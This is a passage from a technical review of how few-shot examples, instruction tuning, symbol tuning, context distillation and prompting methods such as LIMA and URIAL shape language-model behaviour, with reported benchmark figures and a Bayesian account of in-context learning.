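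The zero-shot prompts in this comparison were also better than usual. They began with an instruction, and plain GPT-3 scored 89.8 percent on film reviews, compared with the 71.6 percent that Zhao and colleagues had measured with another prompt. That left much less room for tuning to improve the score on this test. As with Reynolds and McDonell's translation prompts, a clearer request had already improved the results without any tuning.

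### Accuracy and preference

FLAN and InstructGPT succeeded by different measures. Wei and colleagues counted correct answers or measured overlap with reference texts, while Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on labellers' preferences to measure how helpful the answers were. A 71 percent preference can't be converted into a gain from adding examples to the prompt, because a labeller may prefer one of two correct answers for being clearer or better suited to a customer. FLAN's scores also don't show whether anyone would have liked using it.

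Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on academic training data, using about a million examples from FLAN for one model and about a million from T0 for another. Labellers rated both models above plain GPT-3 on customers' requests, but the tuning helped only about as much as giving GPT-3 the few-shot prompt. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the model tuned on FLAN's data 78 ± 4 percent of the time, and to the one tuned on T0's data 79 ± 4 percent of the time.

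Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the contents of the datasets. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. FLAN's data favoured tasks that a program can score. Training on this data had replaced examples well for such tasks, but it gave the model little practice at writing stories or suggesting ideas.

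InstructGPT had its own advantage in this comparison, because many of the judges had also supplied its training data. Labellers who had produced none of that data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result was not just due to the model fitting the first group's individual tastes. But the second group was hired through the same firms, and labellers in the first group agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

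### The recipe changes the shot gain

Examples raised FLAN's scores in every cluster, but *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that T0's performance fell as the number of examples in the prompt increased. Its researchers thought this was probably because every prompt in T0's tuning data had been zero-shot, and they used T0's base model for their few-shot comparison instead.

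Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tested this explanation by tuning the same base model, a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, on different data. Their full mixture covered 1,836 tasks and combined zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and prompts with written-out reasoning. For comparison, they tuned the model on the mixture without the few-shot prompts and, separately, on the original FLAN data from 2021. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU, a 57-subject knowledge test that was not in the tuning data, and average scores on eight tasks that were included.

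| Tuning data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Shot gain | Practised tasks, zero-shot | Practised tasks, few-shot | Shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 | +2.1 | 73.8 | 74.8 | +1.0 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | −8.6 | 72.5 | 62.2 | −10.3 |
| FLAN data from 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 | −6.6 | 68.4 | 56.3 | −12.1 |

Removing the few-shot prompts from training turned a small positive shot gain into a large negative one. The base model was the same, so neither a ceiling on the scores nor a difference in knowledge can explain the change. The result also suggests that Wei and colleagues saw gains from examples because their few-shot experiment included examples in the tuning prompts, whereas T0's training did not.

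Longpre and colleagues found that training a model on prompts with examples mostly improved its performance without them, and vice versa. They had expected practice with examples to weaken zero-shot performance. Making as little as 5 percent of the tuning prompts few-shot improved zero-shot scores considerably, and adding 10 percent or more of zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. Performance peaked between 10 and 90 percent of few-shot prompts, so the exact proportion mattered less than including both kinds. The zero-shot benefit did not extend to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, where the model tuned on the full mixture scored 26.2 percent without examples, slightly below the 27.6 percent scored by the version tuned without few-shot prompts.

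Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI had already mixed prompts with and without examples in InstructGPT's training, but had not tested what difference this made. Their own experiment gives another possible reason for a low shot gain, besides behaviour fixed by training and instructions that are already sufficient. A tuned model may do worse with examples because it was not trained on prompts that contained them, even on a task where their content would have helped.

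## Wrong labels in the examples: what demonstrations tell a model

Each solved example in the film-review prompt shows what the inputs look like, which labels are allowed, how to lay out an answer, and which label goes with that review. If examples mainly identify a task that the model already knows, the pairing of reviews with labels should matter less than it seems to. Researchers have tested this by corrupting one kind of information at a time.

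### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 16 examples of each task to six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3. In one version of the prompt, they replaced every correct label with one drawn at random from the task's list of labels, so a positive review might be labelled "Negative". They compared the results with those for correct labels and for no examples. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six.

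Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so most of the benefit of examples remained. Other changes lowered scores more, as this table shows. The second and third rows give the further loss compared with examples that already had random labels.

| Change to the examples | Effect on the score, in points |
|---|---|
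| Labels drawn at random from the task's list | 0 to −5 |
| Inputs replaced with unrelated sentences | −3 to −16 in three of four set-ups |
| Labels replaced with random English words | −5 to −16 |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to the score without examples, or worse |

The figures for random English words apply when the model picks the most probable label for a given review. Min and colleagues also tried the reverse method, picking the label that makes the review most probable. With that method, switching to random English words lowered performance by at most 2 points.

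One of the six models, MetaICL, was a version of GPT-2 trained further on many labelled datasets, all presented as few-shot prompts. Random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Under one scoring method, it kept 95 percent of the gain in classification even when the examples were random sentences with random labels. Min and colleagues suggest that this training made the model more likely to use the simplest features of the examples, such as their format, and to ignore the harder ones. If so, training on few-shot prompts doesn't necessarily make a model better at using everything in the examples.

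In further tests on two of the models, scores hardly rose with more than eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. A few examples are enough to show the format and the list of labels, which may be one reason GPT-3's curves flattened so early.

Min and colleagues conclude, much as Reynolds and McDonell had argued, that the models had already learned which labels fit which inputs. But Min and colleagues still consider examples the least ambiguous way to prompt for a task. Some losses were also much larger than their averages. With random labels, the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fell by nearly 14 points on a set of financial sentences. When every label was wrong, its score on classification tasks fell by nearly 10 points, though it still did better than without examples.

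Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model can learn from labels. On a two-label task, they are right about half the time and don't follow any rule, so even a model that used them fully would learn nothing about which reviews are favourable and would have to rely on what it learned in training.

### Reversed labels

A consistent set of wrong labels gives the model a rule to learn. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested two such sets in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. One reversed the labels, and the other replaced them with words unrelated to the task.

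| Labels in the examples | "Warm, funny and beautifully acted." | "Two hours I will never get back." |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Negative |
| Reversed | Negative | Positive |
| Unrelated | Bar | Foo |

In the reversed-label test, each prompt had 16 examples per label, 32 in all, and the researchers still scored the answers against the true labels. A score near 50 percent is no better than guessing, and a much lower one means the model has applied the reversed rule. A model that scores 90 percent with correct examples would score 10 percent if it reversed every answer.

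The next table shows average accuracy when every label in the examples was reversed. PaLM is a family of Google base models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM is the same family after instruction tuning. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 is a later model in the InstructGPT family.

| Model | Post-training | Accuracy with reversed labels, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion parameters | None | No lower than about 50 |
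| PaLM, lowest result | None | 31 |
| Flan-PaLM, all three sizes | Instruction tuning | No lower than about 50 |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | 22.5 |

text-davinci-002 had scored 90.3 percent with correct labels, so reversing them changed most of its answers. Small models gave much the same answers with either set of labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior appears only in large models, even though large models presumably have stronger priors.

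GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, and here it behaved like a small one. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but the earlier finding that labels hardly matter doesn't extend to later, larger models. GPT-3 may also have seemed resistant to wrong labels partly because it couldn't do some of the tasks. Even with correct labels, its largest version did no better than guessing on two of them, so it had no correct answers to reverse.

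PaLM and Flan-PaLM allow a direct comparison before and after tuning. On every dataset and at every size, the tuned version kept more closely to the ordinary meanings of the labels. Post-training may not always have that effect, since text-davinci-002 had also been post-trained but followed reversed labels more readily than PaLM did. Jerry Wei and colleagues could not compare text-davinci-002 with its own base model because they could not establish which model that was.

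### Unrelated labels

Labels such as "foo" and "bar" remove the conflict. They have no established meaning in the task, so the model can learn which one to use only from the examples. Most models did worse with these labels than with ordinary ones, but the drop was much smaller for large models than for small ones.

Here, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched PaLM-62B. The effect of tuning ranged from a gain of 28 points on film reviews to a loss of 23 on distinguishing subjective from objective sentences. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthened both the use of examples and the reliance on priors, but the reliance on priors more.

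One smaller InstructGPT model, text-curie-001, labelled 94 percent of film reviews correctly when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but scored 74 points lower when it had to apply reversed labels. It could evidently tell the reviews apart and learn a new name for each group, so its difficulty was with giving a familiar word the opposite meaning.

A model can succeed with unrelated labels without learning the whole task from the examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced every word in the inputs with a random one, using the same replacement each time a word appeared in a prompt. Even the largest models then did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. With intact sentences, the models had probably relied on a distinction learned in training and picked up only its new labels from the examples.

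A test with numbers is better evidence that examples can teach a rule. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. The weights and threshold were random, so a model could only have inferred them from the examples. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models, which were built for programming, beat guessing by 19 points, while the smaller ones beat it by 9 at most. The largest Codex model still did worse than a standard statistical classifier given the same data, and larger PaLM models were no better at the task than smaller ones.

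### Restoring the use of labels with symbol tuning

In ordinary instruction tuning, a model can often answer correctly without using the examples in its prompts, because the instruction describes the task and the labels have their usual meanings. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) deleted the instructions from the training prompts and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters, so that only the examples showed what the task was.

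They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets in this form and tested it on 11 others, with four examples per label. The table gives average accuracy in percent under four kinds of prompt. Guessing would score 42.4.

| Model | Instruction and usual labels | Usual labels only | Instruction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| After symbol tuning | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 52.8 |
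| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| After symbol tuning | 75.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| After symbol tuning | 84.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 63.6 |

Every model improved by 5.5 to 15.8 points on prompts without the usual labels. On prompts with those labels, the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points, perhaps because it had overfitted to the new data, while the two larger models improved slightly.

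Symbol tuning also made the models follow reversed labels more often, although the training data contained none. Wei, Hou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it followed the reversed rule, so higher scores mean the examples had more influence. Average accuracy rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion-parameter model and 34.0 for the largest. The averages only reached about the level of guessing, roughly where the original PaLM base models had been, but the symbol-tuned models did much better than guessing on three of the datasets.

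The loss after instruction tuning therefore depended at least partly on the training data, and further training could undo it. Most of the change in accuracy under the four kinds of prompt came within 1,000 to 2,000 steps of this further training, compared with 40,000 steps of instruction tuning for the two smaller models. Longpre and colleagues' experiment had shown that including few-shot prompts in the tuning data can determine whether examples help. The symbol tuning results show that it also matters whether a model can answer those prompts without reading the examples.

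### A Bayesian account

These results fit the earlier idea that examples make one known task more probable than the others. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains why training on ordinary text could lead a model to work this way. Most documents keep to one subject and form, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. In biographies, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. If a prompt describes Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, a model that has inferred this pattern will continue with "Polish".

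Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change such an inference. Suppose a task has probability p before the model reads any examples. Its prior odds are p / (1 − p), and after k examples its odds are

posterior odds = prior odds × Lᵏ.

L measures how strongly one example favours the intended task. It is the probability of seeing that example if this is the task, divided by its probability if it isn't. The formula assumes that all examples are equally informative and that each counts as separate evidence.

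The following numbers are illustrative. They assume that L is 4, and show the probability of the intended task in percent.

| Prior odds | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 999 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 20.4 | 98.5 |
| 1 to 99 | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 72.1 | 99.8 |
| 19 to 1 | 95 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.98 | >99.99 |

The middle row could represent a base model with an ambiguous prompt, where the gains run out after a few examples, as in the earlier translation case. The bottom row could represent an instruction-tuned model with a clear request, where the first example adds 3.7 points and later ones can add at most 1.3 more in total. The same rule can therefore produce diminishing returns both within one model and after tuning.

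The top row could stand for an unusual rule, such as reversed labels. If the prior odds of the rule are 1 to 999, five examples raise them past even, compared with four examples at 1 to 99. In this simple version, overcoming a prior ten times as strong takes only one or two more examples.

The formula also explains why random labels did so little harm. A correct label multiplies the odds of the ordinary rule over the reversed one by L, and a wrong label divides them by L. If half the labels are wrong, these effects cancel, and the model's prior still favours the ordinary rule. The inputs and the list of labels still show that the task is to judge sentiment. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the model has little prior preference for either pairing, so a few consistent examples can determine which one it uses.

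Flan-PaLM's resistance to reversed labels is harder to explain by a strong prior alone. If each of the 32 examples had multiplied the odds in favour of reversed labels by 4, the combined factor would have been about 18 billion billion, which no plausible prior could outweigh. If each example had multiplied the odds by only 1.2, the combined factor would have been about 340, and prior odds of 1 to 350 would have been enough. Instruction tuning may therefore have reduced the weight of each example as well as strengthening the prior. Accuracy measured at a single number of examples can't distinguish between these two effects.

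Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows. The model must have been able to infer the intended task from its training text. Each example must also provide more evidence about the task than the prompt's unnatural layout takes away. The layout is unnatural because a real biography would rarely jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name.

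They tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the models failed on prompts that followed patterns absent from training. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added, as had happened with GPT-3 on LAMBADA. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar layout initially interfered with the model's predictions.

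### How far real models follow the formula

Several more recent experiments test parts of this account. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* describes one that controlled how clearly each example distinguished the intended task from the alternatives. In an exact calculation, evidence grew in proportion to the number of examples, and examples that didn't distinguish the tasks added none. Models trained for the experiment behaved similarly, and their errors fell faster when each example was more informative.

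In large language models trained on ordinary text, later examples seem to count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used prompts of up to 128 examples that contradicted a model's usual answers. Their main tests used an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted its answers with the formula

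log posterior odds = b + γ N^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. If α were zero, this would be the simple Bayesian formula, with γ equal to log L. A positive α means that evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples. The full model, which also covered direct changes to the network's internal activity, predicted held-out results closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across its five main tasks. A sentiment task with rearranged labels gave similar results.

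Strong priors then take many more examples to overcome. Suppose α is 0.5 (again an invented value), so that evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the first example still multiplies the odds by 4, a prior of 1 to 99 takes 11 examples to pass even odds and a prior of 1 to 999 takes 25, a difference of 14 examples, compared with one in the simple formula.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a related formula with separate terms for the prior and for how efficiently a model learns from examples. On instruction-tuned models, the formula accurately predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed. This suggests post-training had made the behaviour less probable without removing the model's ability to produce it.

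The simple formula also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is clearly wrong for real models. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of coin flips and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next one. Every model initially favoured heads. Flips in the prompt moved the predictions broadly as Bayes' rule would, but the rule fitted better when it multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by a constant with each new flip.

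For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, that constant was 0.88, so all the evidence together can weigh no more than about 8 flips. For the instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, or about 2 flips. Tuning also lowered the constant for Gemma-2-2B, but raised it for Mistral-7B, from 0.69 to 0.91. Three pairs of models are too few to show that tuning generally makes recent evidence count for more.

Gupta and colleagues also stated in words how often the coin landed on heads. The statement had little effect on base models, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent, although they did respond to actual flips. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better with the statement, particularly when told that the coin always or never landed on heads.

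Researchers still disagree about how large a model must be to follow reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size can't override the usual meanings of labels. The paper's main measure can't support this conclusion, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do. The accuracy scores are more useful. An instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.4 percent on film reviews with no examples, 92.5 percent with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4 percent with eight reversed ones.

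Eight reversed examples had therefore changed a large share of the model's answers, but not enough to show that it had adopted the new rule. A single one had lowered scores on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points. This is roughly what we'd expect if the evidence were still accumulating, but Krishna Kumar did not test longer prompts. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored answers against the reversed labels and found that examples improved performance in every model tested, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. A model can improve in this way and still follow the new rule no more than half the time.

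### Instructions as a source of prior knowledge

The worked example represented a clear instruction only as a higher starting probability. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) calculated how many examples a task description could replace. Their task was to predict a weighted sum of five inputs with unknown weights. The description gave approximate weights, and the examples showed inputs with slightly noisy answers.

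For an ideal Bayesian predictor with no examples, a precise and fully reliable description was worth about 106 examples. If there was a 10 percent chance that the description belonged to a different task, its value fell to about 4.7 examples. Its value rose again as examples arrived, because they helped show whether the description applied. After 100 examples, it was worth another 83.5 examples. Examples can therefore help confirm an instruction even when they add little to its content.

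Nguyen and colleagues also trained small networks on this task. Networks trained on descriptions that were right 90 percent of the time gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in tests where every description was right. As a result, they got only 60 percent of the possible benefit. How much a network relied on its prompt depended on how reliable prompts had been during training.

The language models had not trained on the task, so Nguyen and colleagues stated in the prompt how precise and reliable the description was. Without reasoning, all the models used a very precise description far less than an ideal predictor would. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal predictor's error. In a version where one description in ten was irrelevant, the three models tested with reasoning also relied less on a description that the examples contradicted.

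## Making a base model act as an assistant with a prompt alone

Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a fixed few-shot prompt that closed only part of its gap to InstructGPT, but they had spent little time looking for a good one. Other researchers have tried harder to find out how much of an assistant's behaviour a prompt can produce without changing the weights. If a prompt can match tuning, the base model must already have had the abilities involved. But when no known prompt matches it, tuning may have added something, or researchers may not have found the right prompt yet.

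### A prompt made of sample conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made base models at the AI company Anthropic act as assistants with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. A real user's message followed the last one, so the most likely continuation was a reply from the same kind of assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without trying to optimise them for any test.

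The prompt made the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless answer from each of about 200 pairs. Larger models did better on harmlessness too, although the assistant in the prompt's conversations never refused a harmful request. The models seem to have inferred a general character from these conversations and applied it to new situations. The prompt lowered small models' scores on programming tests but raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters.

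A prompt with one conversation worked nearly as well as the full prompt with 14. When contractors compared the 52-billion-parameter model's responses under the two prompts, they preferred those from the short prompt 47 percent of the time. Askell and colleagues left a model with no prompt out of the comparison because it would rarely have kept to the form of a conversation.

### Context distillation

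A long prompt takes up space and computing time with every request. Askell and colleagues therefore trained models to behave as if the prompt were present, which they called context distillation. Let C be the prompt, x the text that follows it and v a possible next token. If w₀ stands for the original weights and w for the weights in training, the loss at each position is

L(w) = Σ P(v | C, x; w₀) log [P(v | C, x; w₀) / P(v | x; w)],

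with the sum running over every possible token. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero only when they are the same. C appears only on the side of the original model, so the new model has to give the same predictions without reading the prompt.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that after a question the prompted model gives a 90 percent chance to a token that starts an answer, while the unprompted model gives it 20 percent. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the loss is 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training raises the unprompted model's 20 percent to 80 percent, the loss falls to 0.04.

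The researchers produced the training data by running the 52-billion-parameter model on the prompt followed by other text, half of it ordinary pre-training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They stored the model's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position, then trained models of every size to match those probabilities.

Training directly on the 14 conversations would have made those conversations more probable, whereas context distillation trains the model to respond as it would with them in its prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. Training on that list instead teaches the model that texts tend to begin 1, 2, 3, which does not lead it to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

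The distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones on many tests and reduced toxic language by a similar amount, though contractors preferred the prompted versions about 53 percent of the time. The largest model had only learned to do by default what it already did with a prompt. The same behaviour can therefore come from a prompt or from the weights, and a model that acts as an assistant without being prompted to has not necessarily learned a new skill in training.

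Context distillation only copies what a prompt can already do, so it can't show that a prompt could replace all other kinds of tuning. Askell and colleagues expected prompts to have serious limits. A prompted model may imitate an honest assistant from its training text without being honest about itself, for instance by implying that it can book a flight when it can't.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

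In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalised the idea that tuning mostly brings out existing abilities as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training. Alignment, which here means turning a base model into a helpful assistant, then mainly teaches it which of its learned formats to use in conversation with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for tuning.

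"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this prediction by tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of these from online forums and how-to articles and wrote or selected the other 250 by hand, keeping the style of the responses uniform and the prompts varied. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65 percent. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

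A thousand examples can contain only a tiny part of the knowledge needed to answer questions about travel, history or parenting, so LIMA must have got most of it from pre-training. But the judges were rating general helpfulness, and a pleasant, well-organised answer can win such a comparison without much skill. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about difficult mathematics or programming. LIMA's safety results were also modest, with safe responses to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

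### URIAL: three examples and a comparison of every token

LIMA's tuning still changed the weights. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested the hypothesis without any tuning. They first measured how often a base model and its tuned version would choose a different next token. They recorded the tuned Llama-2-7B-chat's answers to 1,000 questions. At each position in an answer, they gave the base version the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen next.

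| Rank of the tuned model's token in the base model | Share of tokens, in percent |
|---|---|
| First | 77.7 |
| Second or third | 14.5 |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8 |

Most of the tokens in the bottom row related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about dog breeds, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size. Disagreement was greatest near the start of an answer and declined as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues found similar results for two other pairs of models and concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant.

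The figures support this conclusion for factual content, but they probably understate how differently the two models would behave. The base model was always continuing the tuned model's text, so after a phrase such as "Thank you for asking! The" it was already partway through an assistant's answer. Also, 7.8 percent of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens, and any one of them can change the rest of the answer. A model that begins with "Sorry" instead of "Sure" may refuse a request it would otherwise have carried out.

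Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, URIAL, to produce the assistant's style in a base model. The 1,011-token prompt consists of a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages) and three fixed examples. The examples are a question about renewable energy, a role-play with a detective, and a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Each answer engages with the user, gives a structured list where appropriate, and ends with a summary. The last answer also explains the ethical problem and suggests what else the person could do.

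The next table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for responses to 1,000 test prompts. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the responses to the other 200 for safety.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
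| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the two stronger base models scored higher than their tuned versions. One example was almost enough for Llama-2-70B, which scored 4.62 with it. The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Ordinary examples with plain answers raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18, and choosing the examples most similar to each question from a collection of 800,000 raised it to 3.72. Part of URIAL's lead may come from automatic judging that favours well-presented answers, although people agreed with the automatic judgments in 87.8 percent of the comparisons checked.

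Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning. The open models they tested were weak at programming and mathematics with either method, and the researchers thought that these tasks and agent tasks might still require tuning.

### What happened on harder tests

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*. They tested URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released to the public. They used MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10.

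| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat tuning only on the first answer, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had also used. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points, while the URIAL score rose by 0.10. Developers may have improved post-training faster than URIAL could benefit from better base models, or a prompt written for the older models may have worked less well on the newer ones.

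Most of the remaining gap was in the follow-up answers. URIAL's examples all end after one reply, so Hao Zhao and colleagues extended them to two replies, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original examples and added three new two-turn ones, with a label separating the two groups, the score rose to 6.71, still a point below the tuned version. So much of the weakness in conversation was due to the prompt, but none of the prompts they tried removed it.

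They also tried adding single-turn examples from SkillMix, a set of high-quality requests and answers. First-answer scores rose until there were somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off, while follow-up scores fell. Searching for the best additions worked better than choosing at random. A fourth example found by searching raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81. But the search picked the examples that gave the best results on MT-Bench itself, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

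Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 suggest that prompting alone fails to reproduce much of what tuning adds. This test measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a much stronger reference model, with a correction for length. Llama-3.1-8B won 7.3 percent of comparisons with the URIAL prompt and 8.6 percent with the best of the longer prompts, while Mistral-7B won 8.2 and 8.6 percent. A model equal to the reference would win 50 percent, though the tuned versions of such small models would also fall well short of that.

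Some of the success credited to URIAL came from the settings used to choose each token. Language models usually pick the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Lin and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always took the most likely token, and added a penalty for repetition. With these settings, version 0.2 of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first answer with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the tuned version scored about the same. In this respect, tuning seems to work by making good answers probable enough that the model still produces them when it picks tokens partly at random.

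The content of the examples mattered more here than in Min and colleagues' classification tasks, where random labels did little harm. When Hao Zhao and colleagues paired six questions with one another's answers, Llama-3.1-8B's score dropped from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got without examples. The model scored 6.98 when shown the six answers without their questions. The answers alone conveyed the style, but the mismatched pairs seem to have taught the model to reply to the wrong question.

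Hao Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and training using the same SkillMix examples, which makes the comparison fairer. For first answers, Mistral-7B did about equally well either way with up to 50 examples. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting when given between 3 and 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 or more to catch up. For follow-up answers, training was consistently better, even though its examples contained only one turn too. A prompt can thus teach the form of an answer very efficiently, but training on the same examples carries over better to situations they don't show.

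### Do base and tuned models fail at the same tasks?

If tuning only brings out existing abilities, a tuned model without examples should succeed and fail on roughly the same tasks as its base model with examples. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. They tuned the models on FLAN-style data, 90 times in all under different conditions. The main comparison covered 21 tasks, including translation, inference, mathematics and puzzles.

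The two sets of results had a statistically significant correlation. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean that the order of the tasks by score was the same for both versions. On six tasks far from the tuning data, the tuned model solved nothing that the base model couldn't solve with examples. Both did no better than guessing at tracking seven shuffled objects. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the base model scored 0.7 percent without examples and 58.2 percent with them, compared with 51.0 percent for the tuned model.

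Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets similar limits for both kinds of model. The correlation between tuned and base models' scores is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Some tasks are easier than others for any model, and the scores mix different measures, so even unrelated models' scores would put the tasks in a similar order. The tuned Llama model's scores have a rank correlation of about 0.65 with those of the Mistral base model, nearly as high as with those of its own base model. The correlation is therefore little evidence of what a particular model inherited from its pre-training.

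Some individual results are clear exceptions. On SNLI, an inference test where guessing scores 33 percent, the base model scored 37.0 percent with examples and the tuned model scored 80.7 percent without them. The tuned model had been trained on SNLI. But when Bigoulaeva and colleagues removed all inference tasks from the tuning data, the tuned model still scored 51.2 percent on MNLI, a similar test, compared with 41.5 percent for the base model with examples. FLAN had shown the same pattern on ANLI. Either tuning on other tasks taught the models something about inference, or it brought out an ability that the examples had not.

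### Measuring how much information a model needs

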